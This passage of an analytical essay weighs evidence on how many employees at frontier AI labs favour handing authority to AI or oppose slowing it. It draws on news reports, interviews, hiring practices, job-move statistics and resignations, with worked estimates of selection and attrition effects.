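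Other observers think the view is rare. In a 2025 essay for the Wall Street Journal, David A. Price described a group he called the "Cheerful Apocalyptics", who are untroubled by the idea that AI might push humanity aside. He calls this "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers, according to excerpts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. His examples are Richard Sutton and the Google co-founder Larry Page, so they are little evidence of what ordinary lab staff believe.

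Price also asked Jaron Lanier, a researcher at Microsoft who does not speak for the company, how common the idea was. Lanier had heard it regularly from AI researchers at dinners and parties, but thought that "the number of people who hold that belief is small". He could hear the idea regularly even if few researchers held it. If 2% of AI researchers were successionists, a party of 40 researchers picked at random would have a 55% chance of including at least one who could bring it up (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

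*Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore's Futurism article about Price's essay, exaggerated the idea. Sutton had spoken on the record, and he had said only that extinction would be acceptable if humans were "holding the universe back". That view is startling, but it falls well short of hoping for extinction.

### Factions at OpenAI

The best-known description of opinion inside a lab is by the journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed current and former OpenAI employees for the 2025 book *Empire of AI*. Hao describes a conflict between "boomers", who expected AGI to bring enormous benefits and wanted to reach it quickly, and "doomers", who feared it could destroy humanity. This conflict mostly concerns speed preference, one of the three accelerationist views.

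The labels "boomer" and "doomer" are useful for understanding OpenAI's internal fights, but they don't divide the staff into two countable groups. An engineer working on the billing system, for example, may have belonged to neither camp. OpenAI has also grown roughly tenfold since the attempt to remove Altman in 2023, so even an exact count from that time would be badly out of date.

In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, published by Axios on October 2, Curi (2026) reported that "a small cadre of elite AI researchers" was challenging executives and shaping policy at OpenAI and other leading companies. Employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with lawmakers in several states. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Curi also linked the researchers'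 criticism to Greg Brockman's decision to cancel his second $25 million donation.

OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson said the company had plenty of internal debate, but ultimately based its policies on what it saw in its own technology and how fast that technology was advancing. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had also adapted to a political backlash and now regarded some regulation as inevitable. These explanations could all be true, and nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell how much the researchers contributed.

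The people describing the researchers' influence had reasons to exaggerate it. Employees who campaigned for a policy like to think they won. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, and blaming them would be a convenient way to explain any loss of the company's support. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

Curi's report is decent evidence that some influential researchers favor restraint, but it doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree. The best researchers are so scarce that companies have offered them pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If thirty of them threatened to leave, they could probably change a lab's policy even if thousands of other employees didn't care. The "small" cadre in the report includes only those who pushed for regulation, so many other employees may want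 it but have kept quiet.

### Handing decisions to AI

The second Axios account, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), was published on November 25. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported that a consensus had developed "among some employees" at Anthropic that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI rather than fight to keep it.

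The argument Mills describes starts from self-driving cars. Once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less. Likewise, once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational, or even unethical. The comparison is flawed because a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go and can usually take back the wheel, while people who let AI run a society might lose both options.

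An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often publicly advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Neither point contradicts the claim about employees.

Amodei responded the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI and arguing that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern, but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

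The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In February he had said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. That remark is compatible with his denial, since letting AI choose a treatment is very different from letting it choose a government. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with the denial, because it describes an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But he presented this as one possibility, perhaps with the AI's judgments derived from human values, and he has also said there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

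Amodei's denial is good evidence of what he is willing to defend in public, but weak evidence of what his employees believe, since they may disagree with him.

### "Will" and "should"

The phrase "will, and in many cases should" combines a prediction with a judgment. Only the judgment is successionist, so an employee who expects AI to take over but dreads it is not a successionist.

Dean Ball of OpenAI, who has spent much of the autumn criticizing the idea of a handover, told Mills that it was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" but that people "don't always think it's good". In an October lecture at Harvard, he said the industry's "silent consensus" existed "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). The published version, *The Silent Consensus*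 (Ball, 2026), includes a note that the views are his own.

The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo heard similar views after three weeks in San Francisco. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026), she describes a man building AI at a big lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. He sounds more resigned than supportive. Teslo found that many people regarded a handover as one of the better outcomes, but outright enthusiasm for replacing humanity did not seem common.

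These accounts are broadly consistent. Few people seem to welcome extinction, but many more expect AI to take over humanity's decisions, and an unknown fraction of them approve. Successionism could be rare or fairly common at the labs, depending on whether the term covers people who approve of such a handover. The accounts are not fully independent, because Mills quotes Ball and all three writers were describing overlapping circles that share the same essays and phrases.

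### Why a handover says little about speed

An employee who fully approves of handing authority to AI may still want to do it slowly. The employees Mills describes want to do it *safely*, which requires knowing that the AI is trustworthy, and establishing that could take decades of research. Ball also attributes the view to AI safety circles, whose members have generally been more cautious about pace than the rest of the industry.

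In his reply, Amodei said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job losses, and to restrict how far AI can develop more powerful systems on its own (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). An employee could share those opinions and still favor an eventual handover to AI, and so be a successionist without opposing restraint.

The November report doesn't give a share either. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, so "some" could mean 50 people (1% of the company) or 2,000 (38%). Mills opens by calling the idea "a common view inside Anthropic", which suggests the higher end. But "a consensus among some employees" is an odd phrase, because any group of people who agree with each other has a consensus.

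### What insiders say about fear

Other insiders have described their colleagues as frightened. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that almost everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic saw a decent chance of AI killing us all by the end of the decade, according to *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (Merchant, 2026). Coxon had worked at both companies (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026), so he had more to go on than most. But together they employ well over 10,000 people, including thousands he can't have met.

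Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising very capable AI, wrote, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). If he is right, people who mostly hear from senior staff will overestimate how worried the labs are, and may miss accelerationists among junior staff. However, Marks works in safety, so he may know the worried senior people best.

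Neither man was estimating how many colleagues want AI to slow down, which is a separate question from how many fear it.

### How these estimates go wrong

People tend to know others who resemble them or share their interests. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an extreme case, an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing, and the organizer remarked that most people in the room disagreed. Anyone who judged the AI industry by that audience would conclude that most people in it were successionists.

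Memory adds to the problem. A researcher who talks to 300 colleagues will remember the one who calmly said that humanity should die out, and forget dozens who talked about their training runs. But people may hide such an opinion, especially from someone known to find it appalling. The table shows how these effects could change Critch's 2024 estimate. Its first column shows how readily he met, heard from and remembered successionists, compared with everyone else.

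| Relative chance of noticing a successionist | True share if his impression was 1% | True share if his impression was 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 2% | 18% |
| Equal | 1% | 10% |
| Twice as high | 0.5% | 5% |
| Five times as high | 0.2% | 2% |

Some employees may hide their views. AI Frontiers gives the example of Michael Druggan, who announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of things he had posted about his "stance on AI philosophy". Any colleagues who agreed with him had a reason to keep quiet afterwards, even with friends.

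Reporters look for conflict. The headline on Mills's first story was about "surrendering human free will", while the story's opening sentence was about surrendering "some decision-making power". Amodei denied the headline's version, which is much more alarming.

Sources also have motives. Anthropic's rivals benefit if the public thinks its staff want to give up control, and five days after the Axios report OpenAI published a statement titled *People must remain in control of the future*. Amodei had motives too when he accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before and the price had just fallen below its first-day level. Even Critch had some reason to think successionists were numerous, because he was explaining why he had gone into healthcare, an industry he wanted to strengthen as a defense against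 them.

These errors matter little if the question is only whether a view exists inside a lab, because one credible witness can establish that, even if the witness's friends are unusual. If Teslo reported her conversation accurately, at least one person building frontier AI expects to lose control of it and keeps building it. Mills's sources make it likely that some people at Anthropic would approve of a handover, particularly since the company did not deny it in its reply.

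## Hiring, job moves and resignations

Where people work is easier to observe than what they say in private, and it reflects both whom labs choose to hire and whom employees choose to work for. If cautious people avoided labs they thought reckless, and accelerationists avoided labs they thought timid, job moves would show roughly where each view was most common. But people also change jobs for money or more interesting work, and records of these moves seldom include the reasons.

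### What the labs advertise

Anthropic makes safety central to its recruiting. On its hiring page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, it calls itself "a safety-first company", lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among its seven principles, and tells applicants that AI could pose "unprecedented risks to humanity". The page gives equal space to AI's "unprecedented benefits" and doesn't suggest that AI should advance more slowly.

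OpenAI mentions capability before safety in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, an advertisement for a job improving ChatGPT. It says its staff "push the boundaries of the capabilities" of AI and "seek to safely deploy" it. Another OpenAI advertisement, for its Scaling team, gives the team's mission as "accelerate the progress of research towards AGI". Of these advertisements, this one comes closest to openly stating a preference for speed. But the mission describes the team's job, which is to build infrastructure for other researchers, and someone could do that job well and still wish the whole industry would slow down.

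In one paragraph of its job listing *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026), Google says that Google DeepMind aims to "accelerate high-quality product innovation" while "ensuring safety and ethics are always our highest priority".

xAI and Meta don't mention AI safety in the advertisements examined here. In xAI's *Software Engineer* (2026), the company is "building Super Intelligence to help humanity understand the universe" and wants people who are comfortable "moving quickly". Meta's *AI Research Scientist* (2026) is for a job evaluating new models, where one might expect some mention of danger, but Meta explains the job's importance by saying that evaluations determine "how fast our models improve".

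These texts are hard to compare because Anthropic's is a general hiring page, while xAI's advertises a job building search infrastructure, which gives little reason to mention catastrophic risk. One or two advertisements per lab is also a tiny sample, and Meta may well discuss safety in others.

Even a complete collection of job postings would show only what kind of applicant each employer hopes to attract. Engineers who find talk of extinction silly may be less likely to apply to Anthropic, but the effect is probably modest. OpenAI's ChatGPT job pays $380,000 to $500,000 a year plus shares, and plenty of people would apply for it whatever the company wrote about its mission.

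### Interviews that test commitment

Anthropic also asks applicants directly about their commitment. Its application form asks for 200 to 400 words on "Why Anthropic?", Fortune (2025) reported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a culture interview that candidates have later. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety measures that reduce revenue, which may be because interviewers have suggested questions but no full script.

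According to *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Anthropic's culture interviewer can come from any department and can veto a candidate who has passed every technical round. The article also reports that candidates who talk only about the risks of particular products rarely pass, and that a well-argued criticism of Anthropic helps a candidate.

The question about the stock is a fairly good test for opposition to restraint. An honest accelerationist would presumably object to a company giving up frontier AI for safety reasons, even if he lost no money. But people who aren't accelerationists also don't want to lose their savings. On the anonymous workplace site Blind, one applicant recalled saying they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a sustainable business. The interviewer didn't seem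 to like this answer, although many cautious people would give it. A successionist who doesn't care about money could also pass easily.

Applicants can also learn what to say. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at AI companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Axios. If 20% of applicants opposed restraint, and interviewers rejected half of them and a fifth of everyone else, opponents of restraint would make up 14% of those who passed. If coaching cut the opponents' rejection rate to 30%, they would make up 18%, so the interviews would have barely reduced their share.

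Many of Anthropic's earlier employees were probably never asked the question about the stock. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said it has held culture interviews "since day one", but two former employees told Axios that it added this question later. Posts on Blind show that candidates were getting it by 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has reportedly questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, so he doesn't seem to think the interview screens out everyone with other motives.

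No similar test appears to be documented at the other four labs. If Anthropic's interview works, its employees' views are a poor guide to the views of employees at other labs.

### "Deep believers"

Labs also have unusual staff because unusual people want to join them. Lab researchers described "deep believers" to Field and colleagues as part of an explanation of why labs take the automation of AI research more seriously than universities do. These people believe that AI will advance very fast, but they may welcome or dread that, so they aren't necessarily accelerationists. Jacob Coxon, for example, held this belief and resigned from Anthropic because he thought it was racing toward self-improving superintelligence.

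This kind of selection could make both extremes more common. Suppose that 10% of AI researchers badly want faster progress, 10% are very afraid of it, and the other 80% regard AI as a fairly ordinary technology. If people in the first two groups are three times as likely as the rest to join a lab, each of those groups will make up about 21% of the lab's staff, roughly twice its share of all AI researchers.

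Not everyone at the labs belongs to one of these groups. One lab researcher mentioned colleagues who are "not believers in AGI or something" but still discuss it at work. The labs are also hiring more people for ordinary corporate jobs. SignalFire (2026), a report by a venture capital firm, found that human resources and recruiting staff made up 9.2% of the workforce at six AI labs and finance staff 5.1%, both higher than at the big technology companies. Accountants may well join an AI lab for the same reasons they would join any other successful company.

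### Who moves where

The best-known figures on moves between labs come from the same firm's report a year earlier. SignalFire (2025) tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles and uses the data to help the companies it invests in recruit. It found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to one in Anthropic's favor. It also compared how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. They had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

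Newer figures come from Zeki, a British data company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported them in August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. The table also includes SignalFire figures that OODA Loop reported after the 2025 study.

| Lab | Still there after two years, SignalFire | Engineers hired for each one lost, OODA Loop | Researchers and engineers hired for each one lost, Nolan |
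|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| Meta (whole company for SignalFire) | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

Anthropic leads in every column, but the sizes of its leads are unreliable. Zeki's hiring ratio for Anthropic is eight times SignalFire's. Zeki and SignalFire studied different jobs and periods, which may explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind in retention is only two percentage points. Anthropic had about 300 employees in late 2023, so its retention figure probably describes a few hundred people at most. In a group of 200, chance alone could easily move that figure by five points.

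The ratio of eight to one may also partly reflect the companies' sizes. In late 2023 OpenAI had 770 employees to Anthropic's 300, so more people could leave it. If SignalFire counted moves without adjusting for company size, and employees of each company were equally likely to join the other, there would have been about 2.6 moves to Anthropic for every move to OpenAI. Adjusting for this would reduce the ratio to about three to one. The adjustment might be larger for Google DeepMind, whose bigger, longer-serving team SignalFire described as "ripe for movement".

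The ratios are also getting old. They describe 2023 and 2024, and SignalFire's 2026 report doesn't update them, but Huxiu repeated them in June 2026 as if they were current.

### Do people join Anthropic for safety?

The flow of engineers to Anthropic, which advertises itself as the safety-first lab, may partly reflect support for caution. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because of concerns about safety, and Jan Leike moved there after criticizing OpenAI's priorities. According to TechRepublic, Amodei has also been unwilling to match the enormous salaries Meta offers, so some of his employees presumably turned down higher pay elsewhere.

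They may have done very well financially anyway. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion in May 2025, according to Fortune, and $965 billion about a year later, according to Huxiu. Some of that nearly sixteenfold increase was new investors' money, but an engineer who chose Anthropic shares over a higher salary at Meta could still have come out far ahead. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* that the company's share sale created hundreds of millionaires. The engineers who moved in 2023 and 2024 could not have known this would happen, but people often join fast-growing start-ups hoping for such gains.

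Other explanations don't involve safety or money. SignalFire credited Anthropic's success to researchers' autonomy, flexible working and Claude's popularity among developers, and called the company "the hot new startup". It didn't mention safety, though a firm that advises start-ups on recruiting may look for lessons that other start-ups can copy.

Current and former Google DeepMind staff gave Nolan a similar mix of reasons for recent departures. They mentioned large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, falling morale, and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. Those frustrated by Google's position may have left to work at a lab that was winning, which is nearly the opposite of leaving out of caution. A former engineer complained that colleagues who had joined a research lab were "suddenly" expected to build products.

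Departures from Google DeepMind also don't fit well with the idea that employees change labs to support caution. In the year to August 2026, 25% of those who left went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If joining Anthropic counts as support for caution, joining Meta should presumably count as opposition to it, and the two shares are nearly equal. In June, the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic and Noam Shazeer, who had co-led work on Gemini, left for OpenAI, within a day of each other. Money, or a wish to work on the best models, could explain both kinds of move.

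Safety probably matters to some people who join Anthropic, but the data can't show how many. It would be better to study people who had offers from two labs and took the lower-paying one. Fore reported that Amodei has asked new hires to explain their decision to the companies they turned down, predicting that after five such conversations a rival "gets really sick of it". Accounts of those conversations would be strong evidence, but the rivals have little reason to publish them.

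### An investor's warning

An unnamed OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep top researchers. Technology investors do not usually ask for more regulation of the companies they back, so the remark is more credible than it would be from a campaigner. It suggests that at least some of the most sought-after researchers care enough about safety and regulation to leave a lab that resists them.

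The investor's claim looks wrong as a general rule, though. Meta opposed California's SB 1047 and still attracted about a fifth of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind. The investor may have been thinking of a few people OpenAI needed to keep. Accelerationists at OpenAI would have less reason to threaten to leave over regulation, because a new law would usually apply to their next employer too. An executive who judged only by resignation threats could therefore conclude that nearly all good researchers favor restraint, even if many of them don't.

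### People who resign

Resignations over safety are stronger evidence of individual belief than most job moves, because the people leaving often explain why and may give up valuable shares. The best-known group left OpenAI in May 2024. *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) describes the departures of Ilya Sutskever, Leike and the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger. Sutskever and Leike had led the team responsible for controlling future superhuman AI. Leike complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Krueger suggested that OpenAI was sowing division among the people who raised concerns. Sutskever's resignation is harder to interpret, because he had also helped lead the failed attempt to remove Altman.

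Many dozens of people still worked on safety at OpenAI after these departures. Goldman asked whether they shared their former colleagues' concerns and felt able to speak out, but the resignations are not enough to tell. This evidence is also out of date, because most of OpenAI's current staff joined later.

The reaction of Coxon's colleagues makes his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 more informative. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", Axios reported. According to Curi, several people who still worked at Anthropic endorsed his concerns, including Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science.

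Coxon and Hubinger seem to have had similar fears, but one left and the other stayed. Staying at a lab is therefore weak evidence that someone likes its pace. The endorsements show that at least several Anthropic employees were willing to agree publicly with severe criticism of their employer, but not how many others agreed without saying so.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). That could refer to many problems besides excessive speed, so his resignation is less direct evidence about pace than Coxon's.

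These resignations are a tiny fraction of all departures. If Anthropic still kept 80% of its employees for two years, it would lose about 11% a year, or roughly 475 people from a staff of 4,500. Nearly all of them would leave without writing an open letter. A researcher who quits because their lab moves too slowly will probably just announce a new job. Some of the Google DeepMind staff who were frustrated about the AI race may have done this.

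### How departures change the mix

Departures can change the balance of opinion at a lab even if nobody changes their mind. Take a lab of 1,000 people, of whom 500 are accelerationists in the sense of wanting faster progress, and 500 are cautious. If 100 of the cautious people leave, the accelerationists make up 500 of the remaining 900, or about 56%. In general, if accelerationists start as a share *a* of the staff, and a fraction *d* of the staff leaves, all of them cautious, the new share is

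*a*/(1 − *d*).

The effect is small unless many people leave. If only ten of the 1,000 had left, the share would have risen from 50% to 50.5%. OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers in October had even less effect on the overall mix, although losing a few people can matter a lot to a small safety team.

Where the people go also matters. Suppose the 100 cautious employees all join a second lab that also had 1,000 people split evenly. The accelerationist share there falls to 45%, so two labs that used to have the same mix are now about ten points apart. The combined share is still 50%. If the 100 had left the industry instead, it would have risen to 53%. Moves between labs could therefore make Anthropic more cautious and OpenAI more accelerationist without changing opinion across the industry.

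Most labs are growing, so hiring can easily outweigh the effect of departures. The next table starts with the same lab after the 100 cautious people have left and adds new hires at the ratios Zeki reported.

| Hires for each person who left | Share if 30% of hires are accelerationists | Share if 50% are | Share if 70% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 2 (Google DeepMind) | 51% | 55% | 58% |
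| 5.7 (OpenAI) | 46% | 53% | 61% |
| 22 (Anthropic) | 37% | 52% | 66% |

At Google DeepMind's ratio, the departures still visibly affect the accelerationist share, which stays above 50% even if only 30% of new hires are accelerationists. At Anthropic's ratio, the 2,200 new hires outnumber the 900 people who stayed, so the share depends mostly on whom the company recruited. The culture interview could therefore matter more than any resignation, but only if interviewers can tell committed applicants from well-coached ones.
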